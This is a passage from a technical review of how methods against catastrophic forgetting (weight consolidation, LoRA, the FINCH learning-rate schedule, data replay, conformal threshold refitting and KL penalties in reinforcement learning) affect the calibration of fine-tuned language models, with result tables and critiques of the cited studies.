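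Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on Llama-3 8B in *Continual Calibration*. EWC cut the loss of accuracy from 8.3 to 4.1 points, but cut the loss of coverage (how often a set of likely answers includes the right one) only from 33.1 to 28.5. They used supervised fine-tuning, so their result doesn't show what EWC would do in preference training or reinforcement learning. To find out, researchers could measure each weight's importance on a base model's answers, run preference training with and without the EWC penalty, and compare Brier scores and AUROC between models that users like equally well.

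### Limits that ignore importance

L2 anchoring, the uniform penalty in the two-weight example, doesn't need old data. A penalty of this kind lowered ECE on all six datasets in the RoBERTa classifiers of He and colleagues. It may not have done so by preserving old calibration, since keeping weights close to their starting values also limits overfitting to the new data.

A study of a larger RoBERTa model suggests that such limits can help even when there is no old calibration to preserve. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, put a Gaussian prior on the LoRA weights, which favors small changes to the pretrained model. They set its width before fine-tuning, using the pretrained model's errors on the new data. This gave better calibration on the new tasks than using the single most probable set of weights, or than choosing the width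 after training with a standard Bayesian criterion. The model had never done these classification tasks before, so the better calibration can't have come from remembering how to do them.

LoRA limits the directions in which a weight matrix can change, but not how far it can change in those directions. A few directions are enough to make a model overconfident. For example, doubling the logits of the letters A to D changes only four rows of the output layer, so LoRA could do it at rank 4 if developers applied it to that layer. A model that had put a probability of 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B would then put 0.84 on A.

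According to earlier work that Sliwa and colleagues review, LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less. Its forgetting can increase when the training settings produce large weight changes in directions that don't match those of the pretrained weights.

LoRA's effect on calibration is just as variable. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, in one training run of RoBERTa on the sentence-pair dataset SNLI, full fine-tuning had an average confidence of 0.96 and an ECE of 0.018, while LoRA with a rank of 16 had an average confidence of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.149. On the same dataset, He and colleagues found that LoRA had the lower ECE. Trojan and Gebala restricted LoRA further by freezing one of its two matrices, which improved calibration but reduced accuracy on the new task.

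### Limiting the size of each step

Prashant and colleagues limit how much the model changes at each training step. Their method, FINCH, is a learning-rate schedule based on a bound on forgetting. If η is the learning rate and $L$ the model's loss on the current batch of training examples, a single step can raise the loss on old tasks by at most

$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the network.

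The proof starts from the fact that the average loss on old tasks can't rise by more than the largest change in the log probability of any old answer. A Taylor expansion then shows that the learning rate times the length of the gradient controls this change. The gradient of log loss depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the target probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality limits this gap to $\sqrt{2L}$.

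To keep the main term of the bound constant, FINCH sets the learning rate to $\kappa/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the batch's loss and $\kappa$ is a constant the developer chooses. Compared with a batch with a loss of 1, a batch with a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate and a batch with a loss of 0.25 gets twice the learning rate. In practice, Prashant and colleagues use a moving average of the loss and cap the learning rate.

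Because the proof covers every possible old answer, right or wrong, it also limits changes in token-probability confidence. But the permitted changes add up. If each step can change a log probability by 0.001, 300 steps can raise a probability from 0.7 to 0.94. The schedule also slows learning on data that is inherently unpredictable. When an answer is right 70% of the time, the log loss stays at 0.61 even if the model's probabilities are perfect.

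In their main experiment, Prashant and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B the facts about invented authors described earlier. They then gave it multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows changes from the starting model in points, where one point is 0.01 on the Brier scale. The benchmark average covers commonsense reasoning, general knowledge and instruction following.

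| Method | Accuracy on new facts | Benchmark average | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| L2 anchoring | 83.5% | −5.4 | −12.0 | +13.6 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | −16.4 | +14.9 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | −2.6 | +9.1 |

FINCH learned the new facts roughly as well as ordinary fine-tuning, so it didn't protect the benchmark scores by learning less. Lowering the learning rate of ordinary fine-tuning also limited the drop in benchmark scores, to 1.5 points, but accuracy on the new facts reached only 65.8%. L2 anchoring barely improved the Brier score. Prashant and colleagues cite the EWC paper for this baseline but don't describe any importance weights, so the result isn't evidence against EWC.

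The changes in Brier score reflect both lower accuracy and changes in confidence. If a model gives every answer the same confidence c and its accuracy falls by d, its Brier score rises by (2c − 1)d, which is never more than d. Falling accuracy alone could therefore explain up to 13.9 of the 14.7 points for ordinary fine-tuning and all of the increase for LoRA, but only 2.6 of the 9.1 points for FINCH. FINCH's advantage may come from keeping the answers right, and its stated confidence may have deteriorated at least as much as under the other methods. This is a rough estimate, since confidence varies between answers and accuracy may have been different when the model also had to give a confidence score.

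Prashant and colleagues ran the same comparison after training the model on chemistry questions and on instructions in Galician, a language with little pretraining text.

| Method | Chemistry: benchmark average | Chemistry: Brier score | Galician: benchmark average | Galician: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −10.9 | +1.4 | −14.3 | +6.2 |
| L2 anchoring | −11.0 | +6.7 | −18.6 | +5.7 |
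| LoRA | −2.1 | +5.2 | −13.4 | +12.7 |
| FINCH | −1.6 | +2.6 | −2.4 | +3.3 |

LoRA lost less benchmark accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning in all three experiments, but its Brier score worsened more in each. After the chemistry training, FINCH also had a larger Brier increase than ordinary fine-tuning, even though FINCH's TruthfulQA accuracy rose slightly and ordinary fine-tuning's fell by 5.9 points. If the calibration of stated confidence were just another old ability that fine-tuning damages, we would expect it to survive better in the models that kept more of their other abilities. The Galician comparison is less certain because the paper reports identical reliability results for ordinary fine-tuning and another method, which may be a copying error.

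The starting Qwen model had already been instruction-tuned, so these experiments measure the loss of a post-trained model's calibration, not a base model's. A limit on weight change can at best preserve the calibration the model has when the limit is applied. If the starting model is an overconfident assistant, a successful limit will preserve its overconfidence.

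## Replay of old data

Unlike weight consolidation, replay protects old learning by training on old data, so that damage to an old ability raises the loss. In experience replay, the usual form, developers store some old examples and train on them again. Developers of language models can also train on fresh text from the same sources as the pretraining data, an approach Kotha and Liang (2026) call "distributional replay" in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*.

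The choice of old data determines what replay should preserve. Stored questions with their answers should preserve accuracy on similar questions, and pretraining text should preserve the model's predictions about ordinary text. Neither directly preserves how confident the model is in its answers in a chat format.

### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe an early use of replay in RLHF in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They were training InstructGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3, and found that reinforcement learning lowered its scores on several standard benchmarks. To fix this, they added pretraining text to the objective, which became

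$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\left[\ln\pi(x)\right]$$

The first part is the usual reward minus a KL penalty, here for moving away from the supervised model. The second is minus the log loss on pretraining text. β was 0.02 and γ was 27.8. Training used eight pretraining examples for each reinforcement learning episode, which doubled the training time. The table shows the largest model's scores when the prompt included a few worked examples.

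| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2, F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning over paragraphs (DROP, F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag, accuracy) | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Human raters liked the replies about equally with and without the pretraining text. A stronger KL penalty was not a substitute for that text. In the smallest model, raising the penalty's coefficient β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, didn't restore the lost scores and greatly reduced the reward. This may be because the penalty applies only to replies to the training prompts, while the benchmarks depend on other predictions.

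Ouyang and colleagues didn't test calibration, but two of their bias tests measured how the model divided its probability between two versions of a sentence, such as one with "he" and one with "she". They report the entropy of this division, which is 1 bit for an even split and 0.74 bits for a split of 79% to 21%.

| Test and prompt | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
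| Winogender, no instruction | 0.735 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| Winogender, instruction to be respectful | 0.796 | 0.527 | 0.696 |
| CrowS-Pairs, no instruction | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| CrowS-Pairs, instruction to be respectful | 0.362 | 0.270 | 0.243 |

When the prompt had no instruction, replaying pretraining text restored the entropy almost exactly to GPT-3's level. With an instruction, it restored only part of the entropy on Winogender and none on CrowS-Pairs. We would expect this pattern if replaying ordinary text mainly protects predictions about ordinary text. These results don't directly measure calibration, because neither sentence in a pair is the right answer.

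If the replayed text does contain the same kind of question in the same format, it resists overconfidence strongly. Take the earlier example in which the first of two answers is right 60% of the time. Let p be the model's probability for that answer, and suppose that the old text gives the first answer 60% of the time too. Training then maximizes

$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) + \gamma\left[0.6\ln p + 0.4\ln(1-p)\right]$$

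With γ = 0.1, the best value of p is 0.85, compared with 0.917 for a KL penalty with the same coefficient. With γ = 0.04, it is 0.93 instead of 0.9955. Log loss penalizes values of p near 1 more heavily because the second answer still makes up 40% of the old text and ln(1−p) falls without limit as p approaches 1.

This example has only one kind of question and one probability, so no interference occurs. Replay reduces the overconfidence only by bringing back log loss, so better calibration under replay wouldn't show that forgetting had caused the overconfidence.

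### The first tests of calibration

Continual learning is the study of networks that train on a series of tasks. Li, Piccoli and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of calibration in this field in *Calibration of Continual Learning Models*. They used four sequences of tasks, none involving language:

- Split MNIST has handwritten digits, introduced two digits at a time.
- Split CIFAR100 has small photographs, introduced ten classes at a time.
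- EuroSAT has satellite images, introduced two types of land at a time.
- The Atari sequence has five video games, introduced one at a time. The network predicts which move a trained game-playing program would make.

They compared training on the tasks in order, experience replay with 2,000 or 4,000 stored examples, and DER++, which also stores the logits the network gave each example and trains the network to reproduce them. Joint training on all tasks served as a reference. Each cell gives final accuracy over all tasks, then ECE, both in percent.

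| Method | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR100 | EuroSAT | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order, no replay | 19.9 / 70.3 | 7.9 / 72.4 | 19.8 / 76.6 | 20.6 / 34.6 |
| Experience replay | 91.0 / 3.8 | 40.4 / 38.4 | 80.6 / 11.1 | 29.3 / 48.9 |
| DER++ | 92.7 / 2.0 | 35.2 / 36.5 | 77.4 / 11.3 | 32.4 / 12.5 |
| Joint training | 93.0 / 4.5 | 64.4 / 14.6 | 91.5 / 4.5 | 55.1 / 2.2 |

On the three image sequences, forgetting badly damaged both accuracy and calibration, and replay improved both. But much of the improvement in ECE came from better accuracy. Without replay, the digit classifier was right only 20% of the time. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 90%, which left little room for a further rise.

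On Atari, replay improved accuracy by 9 points but worsened ECE by 14. Average confidence probably rose from about 55% to 78%, far more than accuracy did. Overfitting may be the cause, since the network trained repeatedly on only 4,000 stored examples. DER++ also repeats stored examples, but its stored logits provide softer targets, and its ECE was only 12.5. But on photographs and satellite images, DER++ and ordinary replay had nearly the same ECE, so storing logits isn't reliably better.

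Li and colleagues propose a correction called Replayed Calibration. They keep a second store of old examples outside ordinary training. After each task, they use these and held-out examples from the new task to fit a temperature or one of two more flexible corrections. Vector scaling gives each class its own scale and offset, and matrix scaling applies a full linear map to the logits.

Using old examples to fit the correction lowered ECE in 34 of the 36 combinations of training method, correction and task sequence. With experience replay and vector scaling, ECE on satellite images was 4.7 when the correction used old examples and 15.1 when it used only the newest task. On Atari, ECE was 13.8 with old examples and 34.8 without them.

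Some of these corrections greatly reduced accuracy. With experience replay on the photographs, a temperature fitted this way reduced ECE from 38.4 to 14.6, but accuracy fell from 40.4% to 15.3%. Temperature scaling normally can't affect accuracy, because it doesn't change a model's top answer. Here it did because the network kept the fitted temperature while training on the next task, which affected what it learned.

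### Coverage in fine-tuned language models

Shihab and colleagues studied a related property, conformal coverage, in language models. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a confidence, and the set should contain the right answer at a chosen rate, here 90%.

The researchers set aside questions with known answers and score each right answer by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. With 200 questions, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 181st as the threshold. For a new question, the answer set contains every possible answer that scores at or below the threshold. Coverage is the share of new questions whose set contains the right answer. If someone retrains the model but keeps the old threshold, coverage may no longer be 90%.

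The researchers fine-tuned five models, from the 410-million-parameter Pythia to Llama-3 8B, on sequences of tasks. They used supervised training with LoRA, with 10,000 examples per task and three passes through the data. In the seven sequences of classification and multiple-choice tasks, coverage at the old thresholds fell by an average of 20.6 points, while accuracy fell by 5.4.

One study tested ten remedies for forgetting on Llama-3 8B, using a mixed sequence of legal questions, increasingly difficult MMLU subjects and news topics. The table shows losses in percentage points.

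| Method | How it works | Accuracy loss | Coverage loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No protection | 8.3 | 33.1 |
| EWC | Penalizes changes to important weights | 4.1 | 28.5 |
| Synaptic intelligence | Does the same, but estimates importance during training | 4.6 | 29.7 |
| Learning without forgetting | Matches the old model's outputs on new data | 3.8 | 27.9 |
| Experience replay, 1% | Trains again on 1% of old examples | 3.2 | 25.3 |
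| Experience replay, 5% | Trains again on 5% of old examples | 1.7 | 22.8 |
| A-GEM | Alters updates that would raise the loss on stored examples | 2.9 | 24.6 |
| O-LoRA | Confines each task's LoRA changes to different directions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| PackNet | Reserves some weights for each task | 3.5 | 30.2 |
| DualPrompt | Trains prompt vectors for the tasks | 2.1 | 23.4 |
| CODA-Prompt | Trains prompt vectors and combines them for each input | 2.0 | 22.9 |

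Replaying 5% of the old examples prevented about 80% of the accuracy loss but only 31% of the coverage loss. Shihab and colleagues suggest that training on the replayed examples also shifts the model's probabilities, so the old threshold still doesn't fit them.

Their own method, calibration replay, uses 200 held-out examples from each earlier task to recompute that task's threshold after each round of fine-tuning. It doesn't train on old data. This cut the coverage loss from 33.1 points to 1.8. Computing a single threshold from all the tasks' examples left a loss of 5.6 points, and using only the latest task's examples left 12.8. Fitting a separate temperature for each task left 11.4.

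A threshold based on 200 examples misses 90% coverage by about 1.7 points on average, above or below, by chance. The remaining 1.8 points may therefore be mostly sampling error.

### Why a new threshold restores coverage

Suppose a model gives a question's two possible labels probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the threshold admits any label with a probability of at least 0.1. Fine-tuning then triples the log-odds on every question. The probabilities become 0.985 and 0.015, so the old threshold excludes the second label. The same change turns a probability of 0.1 into 0.0014, and moving the threshold there would produce the same answer sets as before, because the model has kept all its information about which labels are plausible.

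Shihab and colleagues interpret their results this way, calling the loss of coverage "a stale-threshold problem" rather than an irreparable loss of capability. In one example that supports this interpretation, they fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on six language tasks in turn and measured coverage on all six throughout. Coverage on the sentence-pair dataset MNLI fell from 0.87 to 0.34 after training on movie-review sentiment. It then rose to 0.70 after training on paraphrases, even though the model had not yet trained on MNLI. Probabilities that drift up and down could easily produce this pattern, but we wouldn't expect erased knowledge to return so readily.

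A new threshold restores coverage even if the model's probabilities no longer carry any information about the right answer. The proof assumes only that the new question and the 200 held-out questions come from the same source and that the model hasn't trained on any of them. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, and for 181 of them, or about 90%, the answer set contains the right answer. A model that ranked four options at random could reach 90% coverage with answer sets averaging 3.6 options.

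Coverage therefore has the same weakness as ECE, which relabeling can bring to zero even if the model has no resolution. To test whether useful information survived, the researchers would also have to compare the size of the answer sets before and after fine-tuning. If the sets had to grow to restore coverage, they became less informative. Shihab and colleagues don't report set sizes, so their results show that the threshold is easy to repair, but not that the model kept its ability to rule out wrong answers.

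### Weaknesses in the coverage results

Coverage at an old threshold can also fall when calibration hasn't changed. Suppose a model assigns 0.6 and 0.4 to the two labels of every question, and its first choice is right 60% of the time. A threshold that admits probabilities of at least 0.4 includes both labels, so coverage is 100%. After training improves the model, it assigns 0.8 and 0.2, and its first choice is right 80% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated before and after, but its coverage at the old threshold falls to 80%. The large coverage losses therefore don't establish equally large losses of calibration.

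A further problem with the MNLI example is that Pythia had shown almost no ability to do the task that it could lose. Its accuracy started at 0.30, slightly below the one in three expected from guessing. Coverage started at 0.87, so on at least 57% of the questions the set included the right label even though it wasn't the model's first choice. Those sets must have contained two or all three labels. After the first round of fine-tuning, coverage was 0.34 and accuracy had changed by only two points, so the sets rarely included the right label unless it was the model's first choice.

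Shihab and colleagues also report that shifts in the distribution of scores explain 89% of the variation in coverage changes, while changes in accuracy explain 18%. They treat this as evidence about the mechanism. But coverage is the share of scores below the threshold, and they measure the shift as the largest change in that share at any threshold, so the two are bound to be closely related, whatever caused the scores to change.

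The paper reports two accuracy losses for calibration replay on the mixed sequence, and they are hard to reconcile. One table lists a loss of 8 points for Llama-3 8B, about the same as for plain fine-tuning. That is expected, because recomputing a threshold doesn't change the weights and so can't affect accuracy. Another table lists a loss of 1.9 points. The lower figure might come from a run that also used one of the other remedies, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

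The Pythia run also conflicts with the summary. Its average coverage over six tasks rose from 0.90 before fine-tuning to 0.93 at the end, but the average over three runs of the same model and sequence is a loss of 15 points. If this run was one of the three, the other two must have lost an average of about 24 points, although the study reports that results typically varied by only 1 to 3 points. Even if gains on individual tasks are counted as losses, this run's average loss is only 7.5 points.

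The PackNet result is puzzling too. PackNet normally freezes the weights reserved for an old task and uses only those weights on that task, so later training shouldn't change its probabilities there. A coverage loss of 30.2 points suggests that the researchers used it differently. Refitting the threshold should still work, since the proof guarantees it, but the exact gap between accuracy and coverage and the ranking of the remedies are much less certain.

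### Pretraining text and chat models

Developers rarely replay pretraining text during supervised fine-tuning because they expect it to help only with old tasks, according to Kotha and Liang, who found that it can also help with the new task. In small models, mixing in general web text reduced the loss on new instruction data as much as 1.87 times as many instruction examples would have. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, replay improved accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. If replay improved an assistant's calibration, part of the benefit might therefore come from the model learning the new task better.

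Replay doesn't always protect a chat model, and the result can depend on which loss the developer uses. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Llama's original pretraining data isn't public, so for replay they used text from another model's pretraining data or had Llama generate its own. Given only the marker that begins a text, Llama wrote passages that resembled pretraining data, such as scientific articles and computer code.

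With either kind of text, penalizing the KL divergence from the original model's predictions almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks. Ordinary next-token training on the other model's data left accuracy lower than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this training forced Llama to learn an unfamiliar distribution of text, while the KL penalty only required its predictions to stay the same.

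*When to Review* (Atreya, Batra et al., 2026) reports an even larger failure. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on recent text reduced its accuracy on GSM8K math problems from 77.6% to 38.8%. When randomly chosen older text made up a fifth of each batch, accuracy fell to 6.8%. Choosing examples with a spaced-repetition schedule, which brings back poorly predicted ones sooner, kept accuracy at 76.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

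None of these studies of chat models measured calibration, and no published study appears to have tested whether replaying pretraining text during post-training preserves a large chat model's calibration. The closest results are the InstructGPT entropies and the experiments in which He and colleagues kept training small classifiers to predict masked words.

A direct test would run the same RLHF procedure on a calibrated base model with and without pretraining text, then compare Brier scores and AUROC on both plain and chat-format questions. A second experiment could help separate protection of old predictions from the effect of log loss. For text x that a starting model π generates itself, the expected log loss of the trained model θ is

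$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[-\ln p_\theta(x)] = D_{\text{KL}}(p_\pi\,\|\,p_\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[-\ln p_\pi(x)]$$

The last term doesn't depend on θ, so training on this text pulls the model back toward its starting probabilities, even if they are overconfident. Training on text written by people instead pulls the model toward the frequencies in that text. Researchers could train an overconfident assistant on each kind of text separately, including questions and answers in the format of the test. If only the text written by people improved calibration, the benefit would come from log loss on real data rather than from protecting what the assistant had already learned.

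## KL anchoring during reinforcement learning

A KL penalty needs only a frozen copy of an earlier model, called the reference, whereas replay needs old data. The reference is usually the model that reinforcement learning starts from.

### The penalty on each token

For each token $o_t$ in a reply, the developer computes

$$\ln\frac{\pi(o_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t)}$$

and subtracts β times this value from the reward. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.6, the logarithm is 0.41, so with β = 0.04 the penalty is 0.016. The value is negative for tokens that the trained model finds less likely than the reference does, but its average over the model's own replies is a KL divergence, which is never negative. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), many training frameworks use another estimate that has the same average and is never negative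 for a single token either.

The reverse KL divergence is an average over the trained model's replies, so it is large when the model often writes things that the reference would rarely write. The forward KL divergence averages over the reference's replies instead and is large when the model no longer gives answers that the reference still gives.

The direction of the KL divergence makes a big difference to overconfidence. In the earlier question, a calibrated reference gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the trained model becomes certain of the first answer, the reverse KL is only ln(1/0.6) = 0.51, but the forward KL is infinite because the model gives zero probability to an answer that the reference gives 40% of the time. The table shows the first answer's probability after ideal training, when each answer's reward is its chance of being right.

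| Penalty strength β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.917 | 0.85 |
| 0.04 | 0.9955 | 0.93 |
| 0.001 | almost exactly 1 | 0.998 |

The forward KL values for 0.1 and 0.04 match those for replay because forward KL is the log loss on the reference model's answers minus a constant. In math training, however, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, probably because forward KL kept the outputs more varied than was useful.

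### Why many reasoning recipes drop it

GRPO, the algorithm behind many reasoning models, samples several replies to each problem and compares their rewards. Several newer variants, including DAPO and GSPO, leave out the KL penalty. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain in *CARE-RFT* that training for long reasoning can require text that the base model would almost never write, and reverse KL penalizes such text without limit. If the reference model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the trained model gives it 0.5, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 13.1. With β = 0.04, the penalty for that single token is 0.52, about half the reward for a right answer when that reward is 1.

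Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, note that several recent training recipes do well without the KL penalty, while others keep it, especially for tasks whose reward a model can exploit. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, keep a KL term and report accuracy up to 6 points higher than DAPO's on competition math.

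In theory, a reverse KL penalty of the usual strength hardly limits accuracy. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the best possible chance of a correct reply when the reference is right with probability q and a correct reply earns 1. With reverse KL, its log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

For q = 0.1 and β = 0.04, that is a probability of almost exactly 1, compared with a limit of 0.96 for forward KL. Even a heavily penalized solution would eventually be worth learning under reverse KL, so when reverse KL lowers accuracy in practice, it is probably because it slows the search for good replies.

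### Training on math and testing on misconceptions

Li and colleagues tested how the KL penalty affects calibration. They trained the base models Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH for 700 steps, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. They measured calibration on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which they hadn't used in training. They defined confidence as the share of ten sampled answers that chose the most common option. The table shows results for GRPO with no penalty, with reverse KL, and with their "skewed" penalty. MATH scores are the share of problems solved within four attempts.

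| Model and penalty | MATH | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 41.0% | 48.9% | 0.102 |
| 3B, none | 61.0% | 35.0% | 0.210 |
| 3B, reverse KL | 51.0% | 48.0% | 0.125 |
| 3B, skewed | 60.0% | 46.5% | 0.132 |
| 7B, before training | 49.8% | 56.4% | 0.089 |
| 7B, none | 72.4% | 41.2% | 0.145 |
| 7B, reverse KL | 60.2% | 57.6% | 0.095 |
| 7B, skewed | 69.9% | 55.7% | 0.086 |

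Without a penalty, ECE in the 3B model doubled. The reverse KL penalty prevented most of that increase but halved the improvement on MATH. The skewed penalty protected calibration almost as well and kept nearly all of the improvement. DAPO and GSPO showed the same pattern. Without a penalty, the 3B model's ECE was 0.240 with DAPO and 0.260 with GSPO, and either penalty reduced it to between 0.129 and 0.139.

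Li and colleagues attribute the higher ECE to overconfidence, because the model's token probabilities became extremely concentrated during training without a KL penalty. But lower accuracy could explain the entire increase, since accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by more than ECE rose in all six runs without the penalty. If the 3B model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell from about 0.59 before GRPO to 0.56 afterward, so it became wrong more often without becoming more confident. These confidence figures are only estimates, because accuracy is based on one reply per question and ECE on the majority answer from ten.

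Some of the lost accuracy may also come from how the evaluation scored answers. It took the first token of the reply as the model's choice. A model that had learned to reason before answering might start with a sentence instead of a letter, and could be marked wrong even if it would have gone on to give the correct answer.

### How the skewed penalty works

The skewed penalty compares the trained model with a mixture of itself and the reference:

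$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\alpha\,\pi(y)+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

With α = 0 this is ordinary reverse KL. Li and colleagues mostly used α = 0.8. Let r be the ratio of the trained model's probability for a token to the reference's. The pressure on that token is β times

$$C_\alpha(r) = \ln\frac{r}{\alpha r+1-\alpha} + 1 - \frac{\alpha r}{\alpha r+1-\alpha}$$

The derivative of $C_\alpha$ with respect to r is $(1-\alpha)^2/\bigl(r(\alpha r+1-\alpha)^2\bigr)$, which is always positive, so $C_\alpha$ rises with r. It approaches ln(1/α), or about 0.22 for α = 0.8, as r grows, and falls without bound as r shrinks toward zero. For ordinary reverse KL, the coefficient is ln r + 1, which is unbounded in both directions.

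Because a model's probabilities must add up to 1, only differences in pressure between tokens matter. The table therefore shows the coefficient relative to a token whose probability hasn't changed.

| Change in a token's probability | Reverse KL | Skewed, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 times higher | +6.2 | +0.02 |
| 100 times lower | −4.6 | −2.3 |

The skewed penalty therefore barely discourages making an unlikely token likely, but still discourages eliminating a token that is plausible under the reference model. Raising α from 0 to 0.8 improved the MATH score from 51% to 60% and raised ECE only from 0.125 to 0.132. Both were slightly worse at 0.9 than at 0.8.

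This shouldn't protect calibration on the rewarded questions. In the two-answer example with β = 0.04, the first answer's probability ends at about 0.9998 with the skewed penalty, higher than the 0.9955 with reverse KL. Li and colleagues report ECE only for TruthfulQA, so their results don't show how well calibrated the models were on math.

### Learning only from right or only from wrong replies

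GRPO raises the probability of replies that score above the average for their problem and lowers the probability of the rest. Li and colleagues separated these effects by training the 3B model on only one kind of reply at a time.

| Replies used | Penalty | MATH | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | None | 50% | 37.9% | 0.190 |
| Correct only | Reverse KL | 45% | 47% | 0.142 |
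| Incorrect only | None | 29% | 31% | 0.242 |
| Incorrect only | Reverse KL | 40% | 42% | 0.171 |
| Both | None | 61% | 35% | 0.210 |
| Both | Reverse KL | 51% | 48% | 0.125 |

Training on correct replies made the model overconfident. Li and colleagues explain that GRPO rewards every token in a successful reply equally, including any mistaken steps. Training on incorrect replies made the model underconfident, and even its right answers appeared in few of the samples. The researchers call this a form of forgetting. A failed solution still contains grammatical sentences and many sound steps, and this training makes all of them less likely.

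The model must also have been overconfident on some questions, unless the majority vote was more accurate than the single replies. Its confidence was the share of ten answers that matched the most common one, which is at least 0.1. The single replies were right on 31% of questions, so underconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.21, and the measured ECE was 0.242.

Errors in both directions suggest interference more than a reward for confidence. So does the result on MATH, the model's training task, where training on failures lowered the score from 41% to 29%.

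### Why damage to an untrained task looks like interference

In the ideal solution to the KL-penalized objective, the answer probabilities for each question depend only on the reference model's probabilities and the rewards for that question. Training gave no rewards for TruthfulQA questions, so the ideal solution would have left the model's answers to them unchanged. The changes must have come through the weights that TruthfulQA and the training task share.

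The skewed penalty prevented about 70% of the increase in ECE while giving up only one of the 20 points gained on MATH. This also fits interference, because if calibration had worsened only as a result of optimizing the objective, protecting it should have reduced the progress on math by a similar share, as it did with reverse KL.

However, a habit that the reward favors could also spread to other tasks through shared weights. This probably happened in the same experiment. When Li and colleagues gave the models questions that have no known answer, the share that the 3B model declined to answer fell from 37% to 25% after training without a penalty, but only to 35% with reverse KL. The math reward had treated declining as no better than a wrong answer, which is the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. I think the TruthfulQA results are good evidence of forgetting, but mainly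 that the models lost knowledge or skills and their calibration error rose as a result.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

The penalty in these experiments applied only to replies to math problems, yet it protected answers about misconceptions. A possible reason is that the change in a model's outputs on a new task predicts how much it forgets on old ones, as Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor*.

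"RL's Razor" compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions or software tool use, with dozens of settings for each method and no KL penalty. It then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. Models trained with GRPO improved at the new task with almost no loss on those benchmarks. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning lost much more on them when they reached similar scores on the new task.

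To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues ran a small image experiment. They trained a network to recognize digits and clothing, then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for a picture of a 4, so many output distributions solved the task equally well. The forward KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on clothing. A distance that weights each parameter by its Fisher information, as weight consolidation does, explained only 58%. In the language models, KL explained 71%.

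In a more direct test with the images, the researchers calculated which correct labels were closest to the original network's outputs and used those for supervised training. This network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to forget less because it ends up close to the original model. It samples from the model and reinforces what succeeds, so it tends to find solutions that the model already considered fairly likely. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model toward whatever replies the developer supplies.

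Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU with replies from a larger model, its MMLU accuracy rose by 11.1 points, but its average accuracy on other tasks fell by 38.5 points. With GRPO, its MMLU accuracy rose by 14.6 points and its accuracy on the other tasks didn't fall. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training replies at the start of each epoch.

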